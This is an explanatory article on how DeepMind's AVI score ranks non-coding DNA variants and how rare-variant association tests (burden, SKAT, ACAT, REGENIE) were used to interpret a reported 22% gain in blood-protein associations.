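A simple way to combine the inputs would be to multiply each by a fixed weight and add up the results. But the importance of one feature can depend on another. A predicted splicing change might be more worrying at a position that has stayed the same across mammals, for example. The AVI model allows for this by adding a second set of weights, which a small neural network calculates separately for each variant:

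raw score = (*w*ᵥ · *x* + *b*ᵥ) + (*w* · *x* + *b*) + *o*

Here *x* is the list of 16 biological features, which leaves out the insertion and deletion flags. A dot means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the products.

- *w* and *b* are a fixed set of 16 weights and a constant, the same for every variant.
- *w*ᵥ and *b*ᵥ are another 16 weights and a constant, which the small network calculates from all 18 inputs for the variant in question. These weights cannot be negative.
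- *o* is an adjustment for insertions and deletions.

Suppose a variant has only two features, a splicing feature of 2 and a conservation feature of 1. If the fixed weights are 0.5 and 0.3 and the fixed constant is −1, the fixed part is (0.5 × 2) + (0.3 × 1) − 1 = 0.3. If the network gives this variant weights of 0.8 and 0.1 and a constant of 0.2, the network's part is (0.8 × 2) + (0.1 × 1) + 0.2 = 1.9. Adding the two parts gives a raw score of 2.2.

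For a variant with the same splicing feature but no conservation, the fixed part falls to 0. Because the position is not conserved, the network also gives splicing a weight of only 0.3, so the splicing part falls to 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8, which is the whole score. Conservation therefore adds 1.4 to the score. Its own weights contribute 0.4, and the higher weight on splicing contributes the other 1.0, which a model with only fixed weights could not produce.

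The network is tiny by current standards, with two layers of 16 or 32 units each. DeepMind trained many versions with different settings and random samples of the data, and selected six. The published raw score is the average of their six outputs.

### Rarity as a stand-in for harm

The model needs examples of variants that matter and variants that don't, but nobody has a reliable list of either for the non-coding genome, so DeepMind labelled variants by their frequency in gnomAD, a public collection of human genomes. It labelled variants with a filtering allele frequency below 0.1% "impactful" and nearly all the others "neutral". It left out variants at 99.9% or above, where almost everyone differs from the reference genome.

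The filtering allele frequency is a cautious estimate of how common a variant is. For each ancestry group, gnomAD calculates a lower limit for the variant's true frequency, allowing for chance in who was sequenced. DeepMind used the highest of these limits, so a variant that is common in even one group counts as neutral.

The reasoning comes from natural selection. People with a variant that seriously reduces survival or fertility have fewer children on average, so the variant tends to disappear before it becomes common. Common variants are therefore mostly tolerable. Constraint scores such as Orion, described in the review *Exploration of Tools for the Interpretation of Human Non-Coding Variants*, apply the same reasoning to whole stretches of DNA.

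Frequency also depends on how often a mutation arises. A C followed by a G mutates to a T much more often than most other changes occur, so these variants are more likely to become common even if selection treats them no differently. To stop the model from simply learning mutation rates, DeepMind balanced the two labels within each of 96 types of single-letter change. There are six kinds of change when equivalent changes on the two DNA strands are counted together, and four possible neighbours on each side, which makes 6 × 4 × 4 = 96. DeepMind balanced insertions and deletions by length.

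Rarity is still a poor guide to whether a particular variant is harmful. Most rare variants are rare because they are new. Every child is born with dozens of new mutations, and most have no noticeable effect. The "impactful" group must therefore contain many harmless variants, and the model can learn only from features that are somewhat more common in that group than in the other.

Harmful variants can also be common. The sickle cell variant causes severe disease in people with two copies, but one copy protects against malaria, so the variant has become common in parts of Africa. It would count as neutral under this rule. Other harmful variants spread because they cause illness only after people have had children, or only in the few people who inherit two copies.

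A variant can also have a strong molecular effect without doing any harm. The APOL4 variant, for example, has a large effect on expression but falls in the neutral group because it must be far more common than 0.1%. At that frequency, only about one person in a million would have two copies, but several GTEx donors did. The distinction between molecular effect and harm matters for the protein analysis, in which Hawkes looked for variants that change the level of a protein, whether or not the change affects health.

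### Ranking variants within one class

Hawkes tested variants with a frequency below 0.1% in UK Biobank. Nearly all of them would have the label "impactful". The main exceptions are variants that are rare among UK Biobank's mostly European participants but more common in another ancestry group. The UK Biobank analyses therefore depend on the score to rank variants that DeepMind mostly trained the model to treat as one class.

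This can still work, because the score depends on a variant's features and not on its frequency. Suppose that rare variants outnumber common ones three to one among training variants with a strong predicted effect on splicing, but are equally numerous among those with no predicted effect. The model's raw score estimates the log odds, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of rare to common variants. The model would therefore learn to give the splicing variants a score of about ln 3, or 1.1, and the others a score of about 0. Two variants both labeled rare would get different scores if only one had a strong predicted effect on splicing.

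The ranking's usefulness depends on whether the features that separate rare variants from common ones also separate rare variants with an effect from those without one. The training did not test this assumption. It seems reasonable for changes that destroy a splice site, but less certain for conservation, which raises the score of variants at positions important for survival. Blood levels of some proteins can vary a lot without much effect on survival, and the variants that control them may lie in poorly conserved DNA. Filtering by conservation also added little to the Exeter team's 2025 results.

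Hawkes also filtered variants directly by AlphaGenome's molecular predictions. Those predictions do not depend on the frequency labels, so they avoid this problem, but they include AlphaGenome's own errors.

### What a score of 20 means

The raw score has no natural unit, so DeepMind converts it to a rank among all possible single-letter changes:

AVI = −10 × log₁₀(share of changes that score at least as high)

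A variant in the top 10% scores 10 or more, one in the top 1% scores 20 or more, and one in the top 0.1% scores 30 or more. With 9 billion possible changes, these groups contain 900 million, 90 million and 9 million variants. Raising the cutoff from 20 to 23 halves the number of variants included, from 90 million to about 45 million. Equal steps on the scale do not mean equal differences in effect.

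An AVI score is only a rank, so a score of 20 doesn't mean a 99% chance of harm. The top 90 million variants would all score 20 or more even if only one in a hundred of them had any effect on health. The score is easy to misread partly because geneticists use the same kind of scale for the quality of DNA sequencing, where a score of 20 means a letter is 99% likely to have been read correctly.

The raw score can't be read as a chance of harm either. During training, DeepMind converted it to the probability that a variant belonged to the rare group in an artificially balanced dataset.

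The ranking also combines coding and non-coding variants. About 2% of the genome codes for proteins, which gives about 180 million possible coding changes, and many of them probably rank high because they damage a protein. If 50 million of the top 90 million were coding, the other 40 million would be only about 0.45% of all possible non-coding changes. A cut-off of 20 would then be more than twice as strict as taking the top 1% of non-coding variants, which is the wording the announcement uses when it describes the BMI search.

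### Explaining an individual score

Two variants can have the same score for different reasons, such as a predicted splicing change in one and mostly conservation in the other. The Atlas therefore divides each variant's raw score among the 18 inputs using SHAP, a method based on a game theory rule for sharing a payment fairly among people who earned it together.

SHAP starts from a baseline score and measures how much the score changes as each feature is added. Because features interact, the size of each change depends on the order in which they are added, so SHAP averages over all possible orders. In the two-feature example above, the baseline is the score with neither feature, −0.8. Splicing alone gives 0.8, and both features together give 2.2. Suppose conservation alone gives −0.4. Splicing then raises the score by 1.6 if it is added first and by 2.6 if it is added second, so its attribution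 is the average, 2.1. Conservation adds 0.4 if it comes first and 1.4 if it comes second, an average of 0.9. The two attributions add up to 3.0, the difference between the baseline and the final score.

The attributions describe how the model arrived at a score, which may not be how the variant acts in a cell. If a variant weakens a binding site at a conserved position, the AlphaGenome features and the conservation features will each receive part of the attribution, even though the only change in the cell is the weaker binding. Researchers can still use a large share for splicing or expression to choose which of the 27,000 underlying predictions to examine next. Only those predictions indicate which gene is affected, in which cell type, and whether its expression should rise or fall.

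## How rare variants are tested in groups

AVI scores rank DNA changes without reference to any particular trait. To find out whether the highly ranked variants affect a blood protein, Hawkes had to compare carriers with non-carriers, but most of these variants have too few carriers to test individually. With five carriers, even a 1.5 SD drop in the protein's level is typically only 3.4 standard errors from zero, about half what the Exeter team's 2025 study required.

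If a promoter contains five such variants, the same drop across their 25 carriers lies 7.5 standard errors from zero. The gain from pooling depends on how many variants in the set have an effect and whether they act in the same direction. Statisticians have therefore developed several aggregate tests for different patterns, and Hawkes used four of them.

### The burden test and SKAT

Both tests start from a score for each variant:

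Sⱼ = Σᵢ Gᵢⱼ × (yᵢ − μᵢ)

Here yᵢ is the protein level of person i, μᵢ is the level a model predicts for that person without using the variants being tested, and Gᵢⱼ is the number of copies of variant j that person i carries. Σᵢ means the sum over all participants. Almost everyone has zero copies of a rare variant, so Sⱼ is the carriers' total deviation from their predicted levels. Five carriers who are each 1.5 SD below prediction give a score of −7.5.

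The burden test adds up the scores and then squares the total:

T = (Σⱼ wⱼ × Sⱼ)²

The weight wⱼ sets how much variant j counts. Because the test adds the variants together first, a variant that raises the protein's level cancels one that lowers it, and variants with no effect add only noise. The test therefore suits sets in which most variants act in the same direction, such as variants that all damage one splice site. In *Rare Variant Association Testing for Sequencing Data Using the Sequence Kernel Association Test*, Wu, Lee and colleagues objected that most sets do not meet this condition. They expected most variants in a region to have little or no effect, and the rest to differ in direction and strength.

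One alternative is a regression that estimates a separate effect for every variant, but it has little power when the variants are rare. Wu and colleagues instead treated the effects as random draws from a distribution with a mean of zero, and tested whether its variance is also zero. This replaces hundreds of unknown effects with one unknown variance. The resulting test, the sequence kernel association test or SKAT, squares each score before adding:

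Q = Σⱼ wⱼ² × Sⱼ²

Squares are never negative, so variants with opposite effects no longer cancel. If no variant has an effect, Q follows a mixture of chi-square distributions, and software can calculate a P value directly from that mixture.

The usual weights favour rarer variants, on the assumption that they tend to have larger effects. The standard formula is wⱼ = 25 × (1 − MAF)²⁴, which gives 7.3 for a variant with a frequency of 5% and 24.4 for one at 0.1%. No variant can get more than 25. Hawkes tested only variants below 0.1%, so the standard weights would have treated them all almost equally. (Some researchers use predicted effects as weights instead of filters.)

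### ACAT-V and ACAT-O

SKAT still loses power when one or two strong variants sit among many inert ones, because each inert variant adds some noise to Q. For such sets Liu, Chen and colleagues, in *ACAT* (2019), proposed combining the variants' P values instead of their scores:

T = Σⱼ wⱼ² × tan((0.5 − pⱼ) × π)

Here pⱼ is the P value of variant j. The tangent turns a P value of 0.5 into 0, one of 0.01 into about 32 and one of 0.000001 into about 318,000. A single very small P value therefore dominates the sum. The P value for the whole set is approximately

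p = 0.5 − arctan(T / W) / π

where W is the sum of the weights wⱼ². This version for variants is ACAT-V. Its weights give more influence to variants with more carriers, whose P values are more informative.

The aggregated Cauchy association test is named after the Cauchy distribution, which the transformed P values follow when there is no association. Extreme values are so common in this distribution that correlation between the P values hardly changes the probability of an extreme sum. Researchers can therefore combine P values from neighbouring variants, or from several tests on the same data, without working out how they are correlated.

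ACAT-O uses this property to combine whole tests. In the original version, Liu and colleagues ran the burden test, SKAT and ACAT-V with two choices of weights each and averaged the six transformed P values:

T = (1/6) × Σₖ tan((0.5 − pₖ) × π)

where pₖ is the P value from test k. The same arctangent formula, with W = 1, turns T back into a P value.

The table compares the tests on three invented sets of five variants. Each variant has 25 carriers, so its standard error is 0.2 SD. The calculations use equal weights and assume the variants are uncorrelated. ACAT-O combines only the other three tests.

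| Effects of the five variants | Burden | SKAT | ACAT-V | ACAT-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All lower the protein by 0.6 SD | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.003 | 6 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Three lower it by 0.6 SD, two raise it by 0.6 SD | 0.18 | 1 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.003 | 4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| One lowers it by 1.2 SD, four show only small chance differences | 0.007 | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 × 10⁻⁸ | 3 × 10⁻⁸ |

In each row, ACAT-O is within about a factor of three of the best test. In exchange for that gap, researchers don't have to know the pattern in advance.

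Liu and colleagues found the same trade-offs in simulations with up to 10,000 people. ACAT-V had the most power when 5% or 20% of the variants in a region had an effect. When half of them did, the burden test was best if the effects were all in one direction, and SKAT was best if the directions were mixed. But the simulated variants had frequencies of up to 5%, and ACAT-V has less information to use when each variant has only a few carriers.

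They also searched the genomes of 1,860 African American participants in a heart study for windows of 4,000 base pairs associated with lipoprotein(a). With the better choice of weights for each test, the burden test found 8 windows, ACAT-V 123 and SKAT 127. ACAT-O found 153. The windows overlap and all lie in one region around the LPA gene, so they are not separate discoveries, but the burden test did badly on unfiltered stretches of DNA, as it later did in the Exeter team's 2025 study. If the Atlas filter removes mostly inert variants, the burden test should compare better with the other tests.

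### How REGENIE runs the tests

According to Switzerland Omics, Hawkes ran all four tests in REGENIE, a program for association studies in large cohorts. Large cohorts include relatives, who share DNA and therefore tend to have similar protein levels. If three of a variant's five carriers are siblings, they may all have low levels because of something else they inherited, yet an ordinary regression would count them as three independent pieces of evidence. The traditional solution is a model that includes a measure of relatedness for every pair of people, or about 1.5 billion pairs for 54,189 participants.

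REGENIE avoids the pairwise comparison by first predicting each person's trait from their DNA. As REGENIE's *Frequently asked questions* recommends, researchers normally use about 500,000 variants from genotyping chips for this step, spread across the genome. The program estimates their effects by ridge regression, which chooses the effects γ that minimise

Σᵢ (yᵢ − predicted yᵢ)² + λ × Σⱼ γⱼ²

The second term penalises large effects, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, a model with half a million variants could fit the chance variation in 54,189 people perfectly and have no ability to predict. REGENIE divides the variants into blocks of 1,000 and makes five predictions from each block, each with a different penalty strength. Another ridge regression combines the 2,500 predictions into one.

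In the second step, REGENIE tests the rare variants, using the prediction from the first step as part of μᵢ in the score formula. The prediction accounts for much of the similarity between relatives, so their remaining deviations are closer to independent. It also removes some of the variation that other genes cause, which makes the effect of the tested variants easier to detect.

The prediction for each test leaves out the chromosome being tested, because the prediction could otherwise include part of the effect the researchers are looking for. But this also leaves out the common variants near the protein's own gene, which are often the strongest genetic influences on that protein, so Hawkes had to adjust for them separately.

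REGENIE can be too conservative in very closely related populations, such as those descended from a small group of founders. Its developers advise against using it for small cohorts of this kind, but UK Biobank is not one. Researchers also need to adjust separately for ancestry. In their 2023 preprint, Hawkes and colleagues included 40 numerical summaries of ancestry as covariates, along with age, sex, recruitment centre and the laboratory batch of the protein measurement.

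By default, REGENIE pools all variants with ten or fewer copies in the sample into a single burden variable before it runs SKAT or ACAT-V, because a P value for a variant with only a few carriers is unreliable (REGENIE's *Getting started*). In a sample of 54,189 people, ten copies correspond to a frequency of about 0.009%, and most rare variants are below that. Unless Hawkes changed the default, SKAT and ACAT-V could distinguish individual effects only among the less rare variants in each set. Among the pooled variants, opposite effects can still cancel out in any of the four tests.

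### How inert variants dilute a signal

If c of a set's n carriers have a variant that changes the trait by β, the average change across the set is β × c/n. Dividing this by the standard error gives the z-score, the number of standard errors from zero:

z ≈ β × c / √n

In a hypothetical set of 500 variants with five carriers each, five variants lower the protein level by 1.5 SD and the other 495 have no effect on it. The table shows how the size of the z-score changes as a filter removes variants.

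| Variants kept | Of which have an effect | Carriers with an effect / all carriers | z-score | P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (no filter) | 5 | 25 / 2,500 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| 50 | 5 | 25 / 250 | 2.4 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 / 25 | 7.5 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 5 | 3 | 15 / 25 | 4.5 | 7 × 10⁻⁶ |

The threshold for sets in the 2025 study, 8.71 × 10⁻⁹, corresponds to a z-score of about 5.75. Only the perfect filter passes it. Removing 90% of the variants without losing a single active one still leaves an unremarkable result, so in this example a mild filter would be almost useless. (At the gene PLA2G7, the real filter reduced a set from 526 variants to four.)

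A filter can also remove active variants, as in the last row of the table. If it keeps a fraction k of all variants and a fraction s of the active ones, it multiplies the z-score by s/√k. A filter that keeps 1% of variants leaves the z-score unchanged if it keeps 10% of the active ones, and raises it sixfold if it keeps 60%. A random choice of 1% would keep about 1% of the active variants and cut the z-score to a tenth. The predictions can miss many active variants and still raise the z-score substantially, as long as they do much better than chance.

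The example relies on several simplifications:

- Every variant has the same number of carriers, and nobody carries two of them. In real sets, one relatively frequent variant can supply most of the carriers. If it is inert, keeping it does more damage than the formula suggests.
- All active variants have the same effect, and the inert ones have exactly none.
- The trait varies by 1 SD among people with the same covariates. The model usually explains part of this variation, which makes real z-scores somewhat larger.
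- Carriers are a small share of the sample. Even the unfiltered set has only 2,500 among about 54,000 people, so this holds well enough.

The z-scores are also averages. Chance moves the result of any one study up or down by about 1, so a set with an expected z-score of 4.5 would still pass the threshold about one time in ten, and a set with an expected z-score of 7.5 would miss it about one time in 25.

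The direction of each variant's effect also matters. If three of the five active variants lower the protein and the other two raise it by the same amount, the z-score of the perfectly filtered set falls from 7.5 to 1.5. SKAT would normally avoid this cancellation because it sums the variants' squared scores, which here would give a P value of around 10⁻¹⁰. But each variant has only five carriers, so REGENIE would pool them by default and the effects would cancel in SKAT as well. The AVI score probably does not record direction, so a set filtered by it could easily contain variants with opposite effects.

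Results from small sets may also depend on very few people. *Application of the STAAR framework in detecting rare variant associations with Alzheimer* describes an Alzheimer's analysis in which a set of three variants, with 14 copies in total, reached suggestive significance with ACAT-V. The signal came almost entirely from one variant with one carrier, who was cognitively healthy. The protein analyses have some protection against this. On the bell curve that the Exeter team used for protein levels in its earlier studies, the lowest of 54,189 people would be about 4.2 SD below average. One person at that extreme cannot take a burden test past 5.75 alone, but two could come close. REGENIE can repeat a test with each variant left out in turn to show whether the result depends on any one of them.

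### The cost of trying many sets

Researchers don't know in advance which set of variants around a gene is best to test, so they try many. For example, a researcher might test a promoter's variants with no filter, with an older filter, with the AVI score and with each of ten AlphaGenome features. Running four tests on each of these 13 sets would produce 52 P values for one promoter.

These P values overlap too much for a Bonferroni correction, which would have raised the required z-score in the 2025 study from 5.75 to 6.25. Hawkes and colleagues instead based the threshold on scans of 20 random traits, where there was nothing to find. A result that extreme turned up once in the 20 scans, so the chance of a false discovery in a scan is about 5%. This estimate is rough because it depends on one extreme value, and the true chance could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 17%. The Atlas analysis probably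 had a similar or stricter threshold, since a P value of 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ did not pass it.

Extra tests raise the required z-score only slightly. Ten times as many independent tests would raise it from 5.75 to about 6.1, and an effect 7% larger would make up the difference. In the dilution example, good filtering multiplied the z-score by ten. Researchers can therefore try several filters without losing much statistical power, provided that the threshold accounts for all of them.

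Another way to limit the multiple-testing penalty is to combine results before applying the threshold. REGENIE can use the Cauchy method to merge burden tests on several sets into a single P value for each gene. If only one of ten sets has a strong signal, the combined P value is about ten times that set's own, much like a Bonferroni correction. The penalty is smaller when several overlapping sets have strong signals.

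The choice of sets can greatly change a study's results, even for coding variants, which are easier to classify. *Empirically determined baseline masking strategies and other considerations for gene-level burden tests* catalogued 664 set definitions from 234 studies and found that researchers rarely reused one another's combinations or justified their own. It then applied all the combinations to 54 traits in 189,947 UK Biobank participants, and the number of significant associations ranged from 58 to 2,523.

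A percentage increase in discoveries therefore depends heavily on the baseline, and also on how many sets the new method adds. False discoveries are unlikely to explain a large increase, because a threshold like the one in the 2025 study should allow fewer than one per scan on average. But each added set gives another chance to detect a real signal that had narrowly missed the threshold, even if a mediocre filter produced the set. The fairest comparison would give an older filter the same number of chances as the new one.

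### Separating a new association from a known one

A rare variant can be associated with a protein because it lies near a common variant that affects the protein. Suppose the common variant has a frequency of 30%, so that people have 0.6 copies on average, and each copy lowers the protein by 0.5 SD. Suppose also that a harmless mutation arose on a chromosome that already had the common variant, and that people still inherit the two together. Carriers of the mutation have one copy of the common variant from that chromosome and, on average, 0.3 copies from the other, or 1.3 in total. That is 0.7 more than average, so their levels of the protein are 0.35 SD lower than other people's. With 100 carriers, the z-score would be 3.5.

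In a burden test on a large set of variants, these effects from nearby signals tend to average out, because different mutations arose on different versions of the chromosome. They average out much less in a set of four variants, where most carriers may have the same variant. Filtering a set down to a few variants therefore makes it more important to check for nearby signals. SKAT and ACAT-V do not average the effects of separate variants at all.

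The check is conditional analysis, in which researchers add the known variants to the regression:

trait = a + b × (set) + c₁ × (known variant 1) + c₂ × (known variant 2) + … + covariates + error

The coefficient b now measures the difference between carriers and non-carriers who have the same known variants. In the example, b would be close to zero. If the set had its own effect, b would still reflect it.

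Skipping this step can produce many false leads. *Noncoding rare variant associations with blood traits in 166,740 UK Biobank genomes* (2025) tested groups of rare variants against 42 blood measurements and found hundreds of gene-trait associations involving non-coding variants. Most of them repeated known associations and arose because nearby common and rare variants are inherited together.

In their preprint, Hawkes and colleagues adjusted for non-coding pQTLs only if their frequency was above 1%. A rarer one, with a frequency of 0.5% for example, could still create a false association. For the Atlas, Hawkes also checked which associations remained after adjusting for known low-frequency and rare pQTLs.

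When the set includes a known rare variant, adjusting for that variant removes its contribution, so the stricter check tests only whether the other variants in the set add anything. A set that fails may still affect the protein, but single-variant testing had already found that effect.

Conditional analysis also prevents double counting. A promoter set, a sliding window over the same promoter and a filtered version of either may all be significant because of the same three variants. The Exeter team's procedure adjusts for the strongest set, retests the others and attributes the shared association to the strongest set. If an Atlas-filtered set has a slightly smaller P value than an unfiltered one, the association counts as an Atlas result even though the older method would have found it too. Counting sets by origin can therefore make a filter look more useful than the increase in total discoveries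 does.

The adjustment cannot remove a signal from a causal variant that the sequencing missed, which was the problem with CD177 in the 2025 study. The results also depend on the procedure. When Hawkes and colleagues compared the 5,997 pQTLs in their preprint with those that another team had found for UK Biobank proteins, only about 43% closely matched one of the other team's signals for the same protein. The other team's larger sample explains part of the difference. But that team also added variants to its model one by one without removing any, whereas Hawkes's team could remove a variant if later additions made it redundant.

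## Blood proteins: 22% more associations

Hawkes found 22% more associations with blood proteins when he tested Atlas-filtered sets of rare non-coding variants alongside conventional sets. The gain is evidence that the predictions help, but how to interpret it depends on which sets he counted as conventional and how he assigned each association to a set.

### How Hawkes built the filtered sets

The analysis covered 2,028 proteins in up to 54,189 people. Hawkes and colleagues based the main results of their 2025 study on 1,026 proteins, just over half as many. They required more than 99.5% of the DNA letters in a protein's gene and the surrounding region to have good coverage, meaning more than eight reads per letter in over 90% of people. Of 2,891 proteins, 1,644 met this rule. At least 384 of the proteins in the Atlas analysis must have failed it, unless the team had better sequence data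 by then.

Errors from poor coverage, like those at CD177, could affect both the conventional and filtered sets, so they cast more doubt on individual associations than on the comparison between the sets.

For each protein, Hawkes took variants with a frequency below 0.1% and sorted them into conventional non-coding sets. He then made filtered versions of these sets, keeping only variants in the top 1% by AlphaGenome's predictions or by AVI score. Google DeepMind describes this as grouping variants by their predicted molecular effects, but in Switzerland Omics' fuller account, the predictions were used only to filter existing groups.

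The top 1% was probably a fixed cut-off for the whole genome. An AVI score of 20 marks the top 1% of all possible single-letter changes, both coding and non-coding, and Switzerland Omics uses "top 1%" in that sense. Google DeepMind mentions the top 1% of non-coding variants, but only for the BMI search. Hawkes does not seem to have taken the top 1% of each set separately. One set near the gene PLA2G7 had 526 variants, so its top 1% would be five, but the AVI filter kept four. The cut-off for AlphaGenome's predictions is less clear, because the Atlas has many predictions per variant and Hawkes could have ranked each type of measurement separately.

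A fixed cut-off leaves very small sets of variants to test. In a stretch of DNA with 200 rare variants, a 1% filter keeps two on average. If high scores were scattered at random, about 14% of such stretches would have none left, or 41% if the cut-off kept only 0.45% of non-coding variants. High scores probably cluster in promoters and near splice sites, which would leave even more stretches empty elsewhere. The filtered sets therefore cannot replace the conventional ones, and Hawkes kept both in the analysis. Some of the associations in his final count came from sets without an Atlas filter.

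Hawkes ran the burden test, SKAT, ACAT-V and ACAT-O on the sets. In 2025 the team ran all four tests even on sets with a single variant. If he did the same here, some of the filtered sets would have contained only one variant, which would affect several of the results below.

### The threshold and the number of tests

The unfiltered PLA2G7 set missed the study-wide threshold with a P value of 1.1 × 10⁻⁸, so the threshold must have been lower than that. It could have been the 2025 threshold of 8.71 × 10⁻⁹ or a much stricter one.

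The number of sets was probably very large. The 2025 study ran 123.6 million tests on groups of non-coding variants for 2,903 proteins, or about 42,600 per protein. At that rate, analyzing 2,028 proteins would take about 86 million tests, not counting the Atlas sets Hawkes added. A Bonferroni correction for 86 million tests gives a threshold of 5.8 × 10⁻¹⁰, which the unfiltered PLA2G7 set would also miss.

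Chance alone is unlikely to explain the extra associations, even at the more lenient of these thresholds. In 2025 the team set its threshold so that a scan of one random trait had roughly a 5% chance of a false discovery. If Hawkes again searched one million base pairs on either side of each protein's gene, the search regions for 2,028 proteins would add up to about 4 billion base pairs, or 1.3 genomes. Assuming each 2025 scan covered the whole genome, he could expect about 0.07 false discoveries across all these regions. That number would rise to 0.14 if the Atlas filters had doubled the number of independent tests.

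This calculation does not cover false associations caused by other variants nearby.

### What rose by 22%

The figure is the increase in the number of conditionally independent associations between sets of rare non-coding variants and protein levels.

Neither Google DeepMind nor Switzerland Omics gives the total number of associations before and after the 22% increase. But 241 associations remained after a later, stricter adjustment, so the higher total was at least 241. A 22% increase to 241 would start from about 198, so the gain was at least 43 associations.

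The real numbers are probably higher. In the 2025 study, 259 of the 357 associated sets (73%) contained none of the lead variants from the team's single-variant analysis. If a similar share remained after the stricter adjustment in the Atlas analysis, the filters would have raised the count before that adjustment from about 270 to about 330. This estimate is rough because the two studies used different proteins and possibly different adjustments.

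How much of the 22% gain came from the Atlas depends on the baseline. Hawkes tried JARVIS as well as the Atlas filters, which suggests that the baseline included sets filtered with older scores, as in 2025, but Switzerland Omics does not say so directly. If the baseline included those sets, the 22% is what the Atlas added to the older filters; otherwise, some of the gain might have been possible without the Atlas.

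In the 2025 results, 34 of the 357 associations appeared only with the conservation filter or JARVIS, so these two older filters raised the count from 323 by about 11%. The Atlas filters produced about twice that gain, perhaps in addition to it. But Hawkes may also have had more chances to find associations, if the analysis filtered by several types of AlphaGenome prediction as well as by AVI.

The choice of baseline can change the number of new discoveries, as PLA2G7 shows. The gene would count as new against a baseline of unfiltered sets, but not against one that included JARVIS, because its JARVIS-filtered set would have comfortably passed the 2025 threshold.

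Some of the gain could also come from sets with a single variant. The 2025 study required P < 2.95 × 10⁻¹⁰ for a variant tested by itself, but only P < 8.71 × 10⁻⁹ for a set. A variant with a P value of 10⁻⁹ would fail the first threshold, but it would pass the second if a filter removed every other variant from its set. It would then count as a group association even though no variants had been pooled. This would not necessarily be an error, because the set threshold accounts for the number of sets, but it is not the benefit that aggregate tests are meant to provide. Counting the single-variant sets among the new associations would show how much this matters.

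### Why 73% does not conflict with 22%

In a stricter check, Hawkes also adjusted for known low-frequency and rare pQTLs. Of the 241 associations that remained, 177 (73%) came from Atlas-filtered sets and 64 from conventional ones.

If the team counted sets as it did in 2025, it credited each association to the version of a set with the smallest P value. Conventional sets could therefore also have detected many of the Atlas results, so Hawkes would not necessarily have missed 73% of the associations without the Atlas.

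In an invented example, the conventional sets produce 100 associations. Adding the Atlas sets produces 22 new ones and lowers the P value for 67 of the original 100.

| | Conventional sets only | Atlas sets added |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest result from a conventional set | 100 | 33 |
| Strongest result from an Atlas set, already found | – | 67 |
| Strongest result from an Atlas set, new | – | 22 |
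| Total | 100 | 122 |

The total rises by 22%, but 89 of the 122 associations (73%) come from Atlas sets. In the actual analysis, the two percentages also refer to different groups of associations, because Hawkes calculated the 73% after the stricter adjustment.

The 73% alone does not show how large the gain was. The gain among the 241 associations could range from zero, if conventional sets had also detected all 177 of the Atlas associations, to 277% (from 64 to 241), if they had detected none. The overall gain of 22% makes it unlikely that all 177 were new, because the total before the stricter adjustment would then have to be about 980, nearly three times the 357 associations of 2025. Most of the 177 are therefore probably associations that the Atlas made stronger.

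(The 22% is a net change, so this reasoning is approximate. One filtered set could explain two associations that previously counted separately, and that would lower the total even as new associations raised it.)

The share of Atlas results also depends on how many filtered versions of each set Hawkes tried. If he tested ten Atlas versions and one conventional version, all equally good, an Atlas version would have the smallest P value 91% of the time by chance alone. With one version of each, it would do so half the time.

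A poor filter would not benefit much from this advantage, however. A random 1% of the variants in a set would usually miss the active ones and give a much weaker result than the full set. The Atlas sets had the strongest result in 177 of 241 cases (73%), which is good evidence that they often kept the variants that mattered. But that percentage is a weak measure of how much better the Atlas is than an older filter.

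### The shift towards burden and SKAT

With the Atlas sets, ACAT-V gave the strongest result less often than before, and the burden test and SKAT gave it more often. ACAT-V suits sets with one or two active variants among many inactive ones, so the team took the shift as a sign that a greater share of the variants in the filtered sets affect the protein.

In 2025, the burden test often gave the strongest result for coding sets but rarely for non-coding ones. If the Atlas removed mostly inactive variants, the burden test should have given the strongest result for non-coding sets more often. Switzerland Omics reports the direction of the shift but not its size, so it is unclear how close non-coding sets came to coding ones.

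Another possible reason is that the tests give increasingly similar results as a set gets smaller. Suppose one variant with 50 carriers lowers a protein by 1 SD, and the other variants in its set have five carriers each and no effect. The table gives approximate P values for ACAT-V, using its usual higher weights for variants with more carriers and ignoring any pooling of very rare variants.

| Variants in the set | Burden | ACAT-V |
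|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.3 | 8 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 2 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.7 × 10⁻¹² |
| 1 | 1.5 × 10⁻¹² | 1.5 × 10⁻¹² |

In the full set, ACAT-V performs much better than the burden test. With two variants it is only slightly better, and the burden test would do better if the five other carriers happened to have levels 0.5 SD below average. With one variant the tests are identical. Filtering down to that variant raises the share of active variants from one in 500 to one in one, but it only isolates a variant that single-variant testing would have found anyway.

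By default, REGENIE pools variants with ten or fewer copies, which could exaggerate this effect. In a set of four very rare variants, all four may be pooled, and SKAT and ACAT-V then give much the same result as the burden test. A large set is more likely to include variants with more than ten copies, which stay separate and allow ACAT-V to do better. Making a set smaller could therefore make ACAT-V less likely to do better, even if the remaining variants were no more likely to have an effect.

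But small size cannot explain why the sets were significant. In the earlier example of a set with five active variants among 500, a random selection of five would pass the 2025 threshold with a burden test only if it included at least four of the active ones, which would happen about once in 100 million selections. When a small set passes because of several variants together, most of its carriers probably have active variants, as the team concluded.

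But this applies only to the sets that reached significance. A small set with mostly inactive variants would rarely reach it, so the associations come from the sets in which the filter worked well. Thousands of other filtered sets might consist almost entirely of inactive variants. We can therefore infer little from the shift between tests about how often a variant in the top 1% affects a nearby protein.

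Some of the burden test's gain could come from variants acting in a more consistent direction rather than from a higher share of active variants. A higher share should help both the burden test and SKAT, but the burden test has a particular advantage when the variants act in the same direction. AVI probably does not record direction, but filtering on it could still make the effects more consistent, because many of the changes with the largest predicted impact destroy a splice site or an important part of a promoter, and most of these would lower the protein's level.

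To separate these explanations, the team could compare each Atlas set with random sets from the same stretch of DNA that have the same number of variants and carriers. If the random sets showed a similar shift among their few significant results, set size would be the likely cause. The team could also look only at the 241 associations that remained after the stricter adjustment, since known single variants cannot account for them. If the burden test and SKAT also did better on those, the team's reading would be much more convincing.

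### AlphaGenome's predictions compared with AVI

The 177 Atlas associations include sets filtered by AlphaGenome's predictions and sets filtered by AVI. Switzerland Omics does not report the two separately, so readers cannot tell which filter worked better.

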